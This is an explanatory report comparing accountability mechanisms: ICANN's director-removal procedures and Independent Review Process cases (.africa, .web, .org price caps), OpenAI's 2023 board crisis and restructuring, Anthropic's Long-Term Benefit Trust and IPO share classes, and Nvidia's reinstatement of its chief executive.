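ICANN's board has sixteen voting members. The Nominating Committee, a panel of delegates from across the community, picks eight. The bodies for address registries, country-code registries and generic names pick two each, and the At-Large Advisory Committee picks one. The board hires the president and chief executive, who holds the sixteenth seat.

Annex D of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* contains separate procedures for removing directors chosen by the Nominating Committee, directors chosen by a single participant, and the board as a whole.

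| Who would go | Support needed to reach a public forum | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| One director chosen by the Nominating Committee | The participant that accepts the petition and one other | Three participants in favour, at most one against |
| One director chosen by a participant | That participant alone | Three quarters of the vote inside that participant |
| Every director except the president | The participant that accepts the petition and two others | Four participants in favour, at most one against |

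Each procedure starts with a petition to one of the five participants. If a single participant chose the director, the rest of the community has little say in the removal. BTW Media explains that the participant must invite the director and the board's chair to talk before it accepts the petition. A public comment period and a forum follow before the participant votes. If the vote fails, the director generally can't face another removal attempt for the rest of the term, which prevents harassment by repeated petition.

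The other two procedures need a coalition of participants, and the limit on objections makes removal harder. A Nominating Committee director stays in office if three participants vote for removal and two vote against. A recall of the whole board fails if any two participants object, abstain or don't answer in time. The GNSO, the generic-names body, also quotes a rule in its guidelines that, in some circumstances, a recall petition can't be based solely on a matter that a community arbitration has already decided.

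If a removal succeeds, ICANN has few ways to resist it. It has agreed not to dispute the Empowered Community's right to sue, and it generally cannot insist on reconsideration or arbitration first.

None of the procedures can be used to remove the president. Only the board could have dismissed Göran Marby, who was chief executive when ICANN agreed to let Verisign raise .com prices. To remove him, the community would have had to replace enough directors to change the board's mind, or recall all fifteen and hope that their successors agreed with it. Marby resigned in December 2022, and the board chose both the interim chief executive and the permanent one.

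### Whether anyone has tried

Nobody appears to have taken any of these procedures as far as a formal notice. Drazek and colleagues reported no such notices up to September 2022. BTW Media describes a petition from the At-Large committee in June 2025 as the first practical test of the community's contested powers. The petition concerned delays to a review of ICANN's accountability, and it lapsed because no second participant supported it. For 2026, ICANN's *Empowered Community Correspondence* lists appointments to five board seats, notices about budgets and bylaws, and another failed At-Large petition, but nothing about removing a director. This record might not show cases where an individual asked a participant to act and was privately refused.

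The powers of removal are untested. The failed petitions suggest that a recall would struggle, because a recall needs two partners just to reach a forum. The At-Large committee could not find even one in a dispute about the timing of reviews. But reasonable bodies can disagree about timing. The country-code registries agreed that the reviews were in trouble and still preferred a pause. BTW Media judges that the system suits extreme misconduct that everyone can recognise, and no such case has arisen.

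Instead of removing a director, the community can wait for the director's three-year term to end, when the body that chose the director can pick somebody else. This requires no petition or coalition, but it can take years, and the director keeps voting in the meantime.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

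The board then had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outside directors. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from the company the same day. The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the dismissal just before the public did.

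Over the weekend investors pressed the board to take Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, also wanted Altman to return. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Hours later Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to run a new AI research group.

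On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The threat was believable because Microsoft could have continued the work. It ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. California law also voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the staff had left, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but with far fewer employees, and Altman's group would have resumed its work at a company over which the nonprofit had no power.

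Late on Tuesday 21 November the board gave in, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

No court found the dismissal invalid. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety. It found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. Altman rejoined the board the same month. The nonprofit had a clear legal power to dismiss him but had to reverse its decision within a week, which makes this the plainest example of a nominal check at an AI company.

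How much of this was the board's own fault is still in dispute. The directors had not settled on a successor, had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, and could not or would not explain themselves. Toner later gave reasons, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that a company cannot reliably govern itself under the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had not supported Toner and McCauley's account of Altman. If poor preparation was the main problem, a more careful board might have succeeded. But a better explanation would not have changed the staff's financial interest in the share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire them.

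### Who appoints OpenAI's directors now

OpenAI changed its structure on 28 October 2025, on terms it had negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the company (slightly less than Microsoft's share) and the right to appoint all the company's directors and replace them at any time.

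The nonprofit formally kept its power over appointments even though it holds only a minority of the shares. If the two boards disagree about dismissing the chief executive, the foundation would now have to replace the company's directors first. This mattered little in practice at the time of the change, because almost the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards. The overlap lets the foundation act quickly if its directors are determined, but most of them are also the company directors they would have to dismiss.

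The pressures that reversed the 2023 decision remain. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, so a crisis that drove away staff would also reduce the money it has for charity. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032. A foundation board that dismissed Altman today would have firmer governing documents than the 2023 board had, but nothing in the new structure would stop staff from leaving.

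### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, announced a different arrangement two months before Altman's dismissal. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five members with no financial stake in the company, who can choose and remove a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. Two of its aims were to keep investors from controlling the board and to let the company put its mission ahead of their returns when the two conflict. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the company's outside lawyers called the trust a novel attempt to adjust corporate governance.

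Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for that sale sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, with 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
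| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills four. The founders' share alone decides the general vote, so the public's votes cannot change the outcome. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes before and that the aim of granting them was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The founders are keeping this control even though each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

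Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree, the votes of the founders' share follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The trustees could remove Dario Amodei as chief executive only if the directors they chose voted for it, and they cannot order those directors to do so. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying the trust can stop company decisions, unless it means by replacing directors. Even after a successful vote,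 Amodei would probably stay on the board, because the founders' share determines who fills the other three seats.

The trust's majority has also been less solid in practice than on paper. Zinner reports that one of its four choices needs an additional approval, so the trust cannot be sure of filling a majority by itself. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the board as it stood on 7 October. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break ties, so for at least several months the person the trust was supposed to be able to check had the deciding vote.

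### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, when loops looked for the supermajority mechanism in the company's charter. Under the charter, nobody could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the agreement.

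*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing by a writer who covers AI for a general audience, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave before they could reverse the board's decision, whereas Anthropic's staff could vote to overrule the trust, alongside the executives it was trying to restrain.

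The founders' power to overrule the trust can be defended because a trust that went badly wrong would otherwise be almost impossible to correct. Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they represent nobody who could vote them out. The founders also need the support of employees, who do not always agree with the company's leaders. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's alignment testing and said in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe. If the trustees acted over a danger that such staff also saw, the founders might not get their votes. But the employees voting would have most of their wealth in Anthropic's shares.

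So far the trust is known only to have made appointments. It put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on the board in April 2026, and two new trustees have joined since then, in June and October. There is no public report that it has removed a director or opposed management, and its power remains untested. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. According to Lichtenberg, its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and a physicist who teaches at Harvard.

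The trust could in principle act much faster than ICANN's community, because three trustees form a majority and do not need to persuade registries, governments and user groups to join them. But ICANN's participants answer to organisations with their own members, so a removed director would know which groups had lost confidence in them.

### Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang, who had led the chipmaker Nvidia since co-founding it in 1993, resigned on 12 November 2026. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) attributed his resignation to mounting pressure over extramarital affairs. Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily.

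Eleven days after Huang resigned, Nvidia announced his return as president, chief executive and director. The board had voted unanimously after a series of meetings with him and said it was satisfied with his candour. It also said that input from senior levels of the US government had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. The company's shares rose sharply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026). President Trump called the decision correct and proper.

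This case is harder to interpret than OpenAI's. Huang resigned, and no report shows that the board had voted to dismiss him. Nvidia's staff wrote no letter, and no rival company offered them jobs. The process may have worked as it should, with Huang standing aside under pressure while the board and the government looked into the matter. Or the board may have been unwilling to lose him and wanted a pretext for taking him back. The public has seen the board's conclusion but not the evidence behind it. Still, the government had a large part in deciding who would be Nvidia's chief executive, although it had no formal role in the choice.

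Something similar happened at Intel fifteen months earlier. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately over his investments in Chinese companies. Intel's board stood by Tan, who went to the White House four days later. Trump then praised him, and before the end of the month the government had agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. Trump had no legal power to remove Tan, but Intel depended on federal subsidies and Trump could make Tan's job difficult. The threat to Tan's position ended when Trump dropped his opposition.

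Neither episode concerned how customers use the chips. A board or a president may want to replace a chipmaker's chief executive because of a scandal or a foreign connection, but the change would do little to restrain AI developers unless the successor sold to them on different terms.

### When a removal lasts

The OpenAI case suggests that some removals fail because the person removed can take away something the organisation can't do without, whether staff, capital or the support of a government. Altman could take the staff and much of the capital. Huang's case fits this explanation less well. Investors were plainly glad to have him back, and the president approved, but nobody is known to have threatened Nvidia.

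The explanation is better at predicting which removals will last. Nestlé dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, in September 2025 over an undisclosed relationship with a subordinate. The issue resembled Huang's, but Freixe was a career manager whom the company could replace at once, and he did not come back. Intel's board pushed out Tan's predecessor, Pat Gelsinger, in December 2024 after a long run of losses, and that removal also lasted. Neither man had a large group of employees ready to follow him.

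Even a founder with strong voting rights can be forced out. In June 2017, after a series of scandals, five large investors in Uber demanded that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. Kalanick still controlled a large block of votes and sat on the board, so he could have fought, but he resigned within hours and never got the job back. Investors opposed him, and Uber needed more capital. Founders' ability to return therefore depends on whether investors and staff support them, not just on how important they are.

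Those who think the OpenAI case proves too little can point to how often boards replace chief executives. Strategy&, the consulting arm of PwC, found that 17.5 percent of the world's 2,500 largest public companies changed their chief executive in 2018, a record at the time. About a fifth of the changes were forced, or roughly one for every 28 companies. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen, in *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), think such counts are too low because many dismissals pass for retirements. They estimate that between 38 and 55 percent of all departures would not have happened if the company had performed well. Russell Reynolds Associates, an executive search firm, counted 202 departures in 2024 across the world's main stock indices, the most since it began counting in 2018.

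Boards do remove chief executives, and the change usually lasts, but most of these boards were acting for shareholders who wanted better results. A board that dismisses a failing chief executive can expect investors to welcome the news and staff to accept it, since their shares and jobs may be worth more afterwards. If a board acts because an AI company is moving too fast, it is asking the same people to accept less money. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors can price in risk but more often reward speed. The ordinary rate of dismissal is a poor guide to whether a removal on safety grounds would last.

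It also comes from companies where shareholders can replace the board, which is becoming less typical of technology firms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Nobody else could remove the people at the top of those companies, whatever the reason. By that standard, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust, whatever their weaknesses, are unusual because they can change a majority of the board without the founders' votes.

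A board or trust planning a removal over safety could take two steps that OpenAI's directors did not. It could have a successor ready whom the staff trusted. It could also write down its evidence and any objections beforehand, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend for every major decision, so that it could tell employees and investors on the first day why it had acted. OpenAI's directors gave one vague sentence of explanation, and for four days the rest of the public account came from Altman's supporters.

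Such preparation might win over undecided staff, but it cannot stop a rival from hiring those who have made up their minds. ICANN faces less of this risk because its directors are part-timers with no staff of their own. If the community dismissed all fifteen, they could not take the root zone to a competitor. Verisign would keep publishing the file under its contract with ICANN, and the registries would keep paying their fees. ICANN's difficulty is getting four of the five participants to agree to a dismissal.

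## Independent review at ICANN and what happened after its findings

Dismissing a director does not undo decisions ICANN has already taken. The Independent Review Process (IRP) allows challenges to those decisions. Outside arbitrators hear complaints that ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, and a single company can start a case without the support of any community body. ICANNWiki, an online encyclopedia of ICANN's affairs, lists 22 claims since 2008, so this check has a much longer record than the power to remove directors. The arbitrators have found against ICANN more often than not. But in three of the best-known cases (.africa, .web and the price caps on .org), they found against ICANN and the claimant still did not get what it wanted.

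### How a claim works

Under ICANN's bylaws, a person, company or group can file a claim only if something ICANN's directors, officers or staff did or failed to do has directly harmed them. When Namecheap, a company that sells domain names to the public, challenged two of ICANN's contracts with registries, the panel let the case go ahead. BTW Media explains that Namecheap paid fees to those registries and could plausibly claim that a defective procedure had harmed it. A charity with a single .org name might find harm harder to show. Disputes about country-code domains, IP addresses, protocol numbers and ICANN's grants fall outside the process, so nearly every case concerns a generic domain such as .web.

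A claimant must file within 120 days of learning that ICANN's action has affected it, and no more than twelve months after the action. The initial fee is $3,750, or $8,625 if the claimant seeks an unspecified amount of money, according to ICANNWiki. ICANN encourages the two sides to hold private talks before the claimant files. The talks are voluntary, but a claimant that doesn't take part in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's legal fees. ICANN suspends the disputed action during the talks, which gives anyone about to lose a domain a reason to request them.

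Each side then picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution, the international arm of the American Arbitration Association, administers the case. A claimant that cannot wait for the full panel can ask an emergency panelist to pause the disputed action. The claimant must show that no later remedy would make up for the harm, that its case raises at least serious questions, and that waiting would hurt it far more than a pause would hurt ICANN.

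The panel examines the facts afresh, without presuming that ICANN was right. But when a claim concerns how the directors exercised their legal duties, the panel must accept their judgment if it was reasonable.

ICANN's bylaws call independent review final and binding arbitration, and a court can enforce the decision without hearing the facts again. But only part of the decision is binding. Although a panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules and settle who pays the costs, it can only recommend what ICANN should do next. The panel in Namecheap's case traced this distinction to the IRP's creation in 2002 and held that the 2016 rewrite of the bylaws had not changed it. ICANN (2024) quoted that passage at length when it defended itself against Namecheap a second time.

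ICANN's board must respond publicly to an independent review decision, at its next meeting if possible, and give reasons for accepting or rejecting it. If the board rejects the decision, the claimant can go to court. When the Empowered Community brings a case and wins, however, the board must comply within 30 days.

ICANN normally pays for the arbitrators and the administration, and each side pays its own lawyers. If the panel finds a claim or defence frivolous or abusive, it can make the loser pay the winner's fees. The bylaws set a target of six months from filing to decision, but all fifteen decided cases in ICANNWiki's table took at least eleven months. The two that panels decided under the 2016 rules took about 30 and 34 months.

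ICANN also offers a cheaper route, the request for reconsideration, which its own board decides. Requesters have 30 days to file and 25 pages to make their argument. They must show that ICANN went against its mission or policies, ignored important information, or relied on false information. ICANN's ombudsman, who handles complaints, normally gives an opinion within 15 days. A committee of the board then makes a recommendation, which the full board does not have to follow, and the board must decide within 135 days. The directors therefore judge complaints about themselves or their own staff. The Empowered Community can also file a request, and the At-Large committee petitioned for it to do so in 2025, but the petition failed.

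### .africa

Bekele's company, DotConnectAfrica, applied for .africa in 2012, as did ZA Central Registry, a South African registry backed by the African Union Commission. The Governmental Advisory Committee advised ICANN to reject DotConnectAfrica's application. The board accepted that advice in 2013 and refused to reconsider, and in October the company filed for independent review.

ICANN's board then held that a panel's findings were only advisory, according to CircleID (2014). The arbitrators ruled that their decision would be binding. In July 2015 they found that the board had broken its articles and bylaws by accepting the governments' objection without treating DotConnectAfrica's application neutrally and fairly. They recommended that ICANN stop preparing to give .africa to the South African registry and let DotConnectAfrica's application continue. ICANN also had to refund about $198,000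 of the panel's costs.

A week later the board told its staff to resume the evaluation "as quickly as possible", in a resolution that Domain Mondo (2015) reproduced. ICANN required an applicant for a continent's name to show support from 60 percent of that continent's national governments. Early in 2016 the evaluators decided that DotConnectAfrica had not done so, and it failed the evaluation. The company sued ICANN in California, and .africa entered the root zone under the South African registry in February 2017, while the case was still running.

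In CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, Bekele says she didn't file a second claim because the IRP then covered the actions of the board but not those of staff, who did the evaluation. ICANN told the court that she should have gone back to the IRP anyway. The case ended because of an earlier argument by DotConnectAfrica. It had told the arbitrators that it had signed away its right to sue, which helped persuade them to treat their decision as binding. A Los Angeles judge held in 2019 that it therefore could not sue, and an appeal court agreed in 2021.

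The .africa finding returned the application from Bekele's company to the process, but the company did not win the domain. It is unclear whether the board's original breach ultimately harmed the company, since its rival had the African Union's support and would have been the favourite in any fair contest. Bekele disputes that the contest was fair, citing sworn testimony by a former ICANN chief executive about his part in drafting an endorsement from the African Union Commission. No court has ruled on that evidence.

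### .web

Seven companies applied for .web in 2012, and many in the industry thought it was the new domain most likely to compete with .com. Verisign, which runs .com, did not apply. In August 2015 it made a confidential agreement with one applicant, a small company called Nu Dot Co, which would bid with Verisign's money and then hand over the domain. The other applicants wanted to decide who got .web in a private auction, where the losers share the winner's payment. Domain Name Wire reports that one of them promised Nu Dot Co at least $17 million if it lost. Nu Dot Co refused, which forced a public auction run by ICANN.

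The auction for .web took place on 27 July 2016. Nu Dot Co won with a bid of $142 million and paid $135 million, the top bid of the runner-up, Afilias, a registry company based in Ireland. Verisign revealed its deal with Nu Dot Co soon afterwards, and Afilias complained. ICANN's lawyers obtained the agreement from Verisign, together with a defence of it, and ICANN then sent the interested companies a questionnaire. Afilias had to answer without having seen the agreement, according to the *Request for Independent Review Process* (2023) that it later filed under its new name, Altanovo. In November 2016 the board decided to do nothing while another applicant's complaint was pending, and it didn't tell the companies. In June 2018 ICANN moved to give .web to Nu Dot Co, although it had never decided whether the deal with Verisign broke the rules.

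Afilias asked for talks, which froze the handover, and filed its claim that November. In May 2021 the panel found that ICANN had breached two provisions of its bylaws by using the questionnaire unfairly and avoiding the question it was supposed to answer. But the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dot Co or to award .web to Afilias, because ICANN had to decide first whether anyone had broken the auction rules.

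Both sides claimed victory. Afilias announced that it had prevailed, while CircleID's *IRP Panel Dismisses Afilias' Claims to Reverse .WEB Auction* (2021) treated the ruling as a defeat for Afilias. ICANN had to pay Afilias about $930,000 to cover Afilias's share of the arbitration costs and its legal fees for seeking emergency relief. Afilias then asked the panel to revisit its decision. In December 2021 the arbitrators found the request frivolous and ordered Afilias to pay ICANN nearly $237,000.

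On 30 April 2023, almost two years after the panel sent the decision back to it, the board concluded that Nu Dot Co had broken no rule and that the handover could go ahead. Afilias, by then called Altanovo, filed a second claim that July. The panel for that claim was complete in March 2024 and held its hearing in November 2025. In July 2026 Altanovo withdrew the claim, and Verisign took over .web after a settlement whose terms are confidential. Domain Incite suspects, in *.web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, which neither company has confirmed.

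Nobody outside ICANN has ruled on whether the board's 2023 decision was right. The first panel left the question to the board, and the second never gave its answer. Altanovo had argued that ICANN had a reason to favour Verisign, its largest source of revenue. It also alleged that a Verisign employee had chaired the committee that revised the IRP's rules, and that late changes in October 2018 allowed Verisign to take part in the first case. Whether or not ICANN favoured Verisign, an employee of a company with a direct interest in a dispute should not chair the group that writes the rules for hearing it.

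Altanovo's persistence greatly delayed .web. CircleID (2023) reports that, by the board's estimate, the disputes had already held it up for more than six years when the board ruled in 2023. The full delay came to ten years. Verisign's supporters called this an abuse of the process. But if Domain Incite is right about the payment, Altanovo gained more from its power to delay than from its favourable ruling.

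### The price caps on .org and .info

ICANN's 2013 contracts with the registries for .org and .info limited price rises to 10 percent a year. When the contracts came up for renewal in 2019, ICANN proposed moving both to its standard contract, which has no price cap. It received more than 3,200 comments about .org, most of them opposed to the proposal. ICANN's staff signed the new contracts on 30 June without a vote by the board.

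Namecheap filed its claim in February 2020, and it was decided on 23 December 2022. The panel found that ICANN had not acted as openly as its bylaws require, that removing price caps was a policy decision for the board, not staff, and that ICANN had not followed a proper procedure for serving the global public interest. Domain Incite's *IRP panel tells ICANN to stop being so secretive, again* reports that senior staff copied lawyers in on internal messages so that ICANN could later withhold them as privileged, and that ICANN had produced "almost none" of its papers on the decision to remove the caps.

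Namecheap had asked the panel to annul the decision to drop the caps, but the panel said it had no authority to do so, and it did not rule on whether the caps should have stayed. It recommended that the board consider several steps, including a study of whether the two registries had enough market power to justify caps, talks with them about restoring limits, and clearer rules on which decisions belong to the board. ICANN had to pay the arbitrators' bill of $841,894.76 and reimburse Namecheap $58,750.

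In January 2023 the board acknowledged the findings, paid, and asked a committee to consider the rest. That June it ordered a study from the economist Gregory Leonard, who reported in February 2024 that neither registry had substantial and lasting market power. He noted that .org's price had not risen since 2019. ICANN let Namecheap respond, and Leonard replied in a second report. On 10 November 2024 the board decided to leave the contracts without price caps. According to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024), the board also wanted to know whether clearer rules on decisions and public comments would help. The panel had recommended that it consider changing those rules.

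Meanwhile, Namecheap had sued in Los Angeles in January 2024 to make ICANN carry out the recommendations. ICANN replied that Namecheap was trying to turn recommendations into requirements, but failed to have the case dismissed. In February 2025 the court confirmed the panel's decision. Namecheap then asked the judge to order ICANN to discuss price limits with the registries. Domain Incite reports that the judge refused in the summer of 2025 because ICANN had considered the recommendations and rejected none of the findings, so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce".

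Namecheap had also filed a second IRP claim in September 2024, asking a new panel to order ICANN to annul its decision. *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the company dropped the claim in November 2025 and the panel closed it on 16 December. Namecheap remains free to file again. The contracts still had no price caps at the end of July 2026.

ICANN has a reasonable defence. Its breach was procedural, and the usual remedy is to make the decision again using a proper procedure, which may lead to the same answer. The board commissioned and published outside evidence, but by then the registries had signed ten-year contracts, and restoring the price caps would have meant persuading them to give something up. The evidence also came from years when both registries knew that Namecheap was challenging their freedom to raise prices, which may have discouraged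 increases.

The practical effect has been small so far. Murphy reports that the registry's price for .info rose from $10.84 in 2019 to $19. The old cap would have allowed about $19.20 after six annual rises of 10 percent. Registrants have mainly lost protection against future increases.

### How many findings changed an outcome

By a rough count from ICANNWiki's table of 22 claims, 15 ended in a decision between February 2010 and December 2022. Ten of those decisions found at least one breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws, and ICANN won the other five. Five more claims were withdrawn, settled or closed without a decision, and two were still open at the end of the period the table covers. The table omits the second claims by Altanovo and Namecheap, neither of which produced a ruling.

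The table doesn't record what happened after each finding, so the one below compares the decision each claimant challenged with who later received the domain, or with the current contract. An outcome counts as changed if the decision no longer stood, even if that took years and other pressures contributed.

| Finding | Claimant and domain | What followed | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | ICM Registry, .xxx | ICANN approved the domain in 2011 | Yes |
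| 2015 | DotConnectAfrica, .africa | Went to the rival applicant | No |
| 2016 | Dot Registry, .inc, .llc and .llp | Did not get the priority it sought | No |
| 2016 | Corn Lake, .charity | Won a fresh review and got the domain | Yes |
| 2016 | Gulf Cooperation Council, .persiangulf | ICANN never added the domain, as the council wished | Yes |
| 2017 | dot Sport, .sport | Went to the rival applicant | No |
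| 2017 | Amazon, .amazon | Got the domain in 2020 | Yes |
| 2017 | Asia Green, .islam and .halal | Board refused both domains | No |
| 2021 | Afilias, .web | Went to the winning bidder | No |
| 2022 | Namecheap, .org and .info | Contracts still without caps | No |

By this count, four of the ten findings changed the outcome. A stricter count would leave out .amazon, because the panel's finding only reopened the question. It told the board to exercise its own judgment instead of treating governments' advice as conclusive, and Amazon got its domain only after years of negotiation with South American governments that objected to it.

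All four successes began before the handover of October 2016. In an ICANN statement, Göran Marby, then its chief executive, called the .web case the first test of the process since the handover had strengthened it. The .web and Namecheap rulings, the only two in the table under the strengthened rules, went against ICANN but did not change the result.

Two cases are too few to show much about the new rules, and the older ones follow no simple pattern. Only the claimant had applied for .xxx or .amazon, so ICANN could reverse itself without taking the domain from another company. But .charity had a rival applicant, and Asia Green was waiting for .persiangulf when the arbitrators recommended that ICANN not sign a contract with it. Rival applicants also stood to lose .africa, .sport and .web, and the findings in those cases changed nothing. In Namecheap's case, the registries had signed contracts.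 Governments opposed .islam and .halal, and the board sided with them even though there was no rival applicant.

In three of the ten cases (.africa, .sport and Dot Registry's), the arbitrators also faulted the board's handling of an earlier request to reconsider. In 2024 members of the council that makes policy for generic domains complained that ICANN's lawyers treat such requests as contests to win, and Domain Incite reports that almost all of the dozens filed over the years have failed. One came from a group of trademark owners and their lawyers. The group objected that ICANN had used a clause in its grant programme's terms to bar applicants from appealing, without first changing the bylaws. The board's committee dismissed the request because the group had shown no specific harm to itself. Susan Payne, who spoke for the group, said it had invited others to join the request but none had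 the money.

The council members discussed having the Empowered Community bring an IRP claim. ICANN would have to pay for the claim, and the community had never brought one. Jeff Neuman, who sat with the council members as a liaison, warned of "years of litigation, outside counsel, and no progress".

### The standing panel

ICANN's bylaws provide for a standing panel of at least seven trained experts, from which each case would draw its three arbitrators. The panel was meant to save the months that parties spend finding suitable arbitrators, and to ensure that those hearing cases already know the field. ICANN first promised such a panel more than a decade before it had one. In January 2024 the board approved twelve of the 99 people who had expressed interest, choosing from a list drawn up by community representatives. ICANN published their names that September.

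Most of the panelists are lawyers and law professors with long experience of arbitration, according to Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*. One is from Africa and the rest are from Europe or North America. The bylaws call for reasonable efforts towards regional diversity, and the absence of anyone from Asia or Latin America matters because claimants have included companies from Turkey and the Gulf.

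A losing party has 60 days to appeal to the full standing panel, but until 2024 there was no such panel to hear an appeal. Its members serve five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for serious misconduct such as corruption or fraud, which should make it easier for them to rule against ICANN. But ICANN pays them, its board confirmed their selection, and Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in these cases, is drafting the revised rules.

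Altanovo's and Namecheap's second claims were both open when ICANN named the twelve members of the standing panel, and both ended without a ruling. The panel has therefore not been tested as a way to make cases faster or cheaper.

### Whether a finding without a remedy is enough

Bekele condemns the whole system on the basis of this record, arguing that "accountability without remedy is not accountability" but documentation. She grants that a declaration has value as a precedent and that the rules are broader than when she filed. But she objects that a company that loses a unique domain through ICANN's misconduct needs to be restored to the position it would otherwise have been in, and the process can't reliably do that. Companies applying for new domains in the current round also sign broad waivers of their right to sue over ICANN's decisions, so the IRP may be their only forum.

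One reply is that arbitrators should not run the registry, because they are experts in law, not domain names. A panel that awarded the domain whenever it found a breach would be making decisions that ICANN's community never authorized it to make. The .web case supports this. Nu Dot Co had accused Afilias of breaking the auction's rules by contacting it during a blackout period. CircleID (2021) reports the panel's view that ICANN had to examine all such accusations first. If the panel had given .web to Afilias, it might have rewarded a company that itself deserved disqualification.

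That argument justifies refusing to award a domain, but not refusing to cancel an unlawful decision. American courts that review government agencies can usually set a decision aside and send it back without telling the agency what to decide. ICANN's panels cannot do this. With that power, Namecheap's panel could have restored the old caps until the board had considered the question properly, and the registries would have had to argue for a change instead of keeping one. The main objection is that the registries were not parties to the case and had contracts they were entitled to rely on. A rule that brought them into the proceedings would meet part of that objection, as Verisign's participation in the .web case shows.

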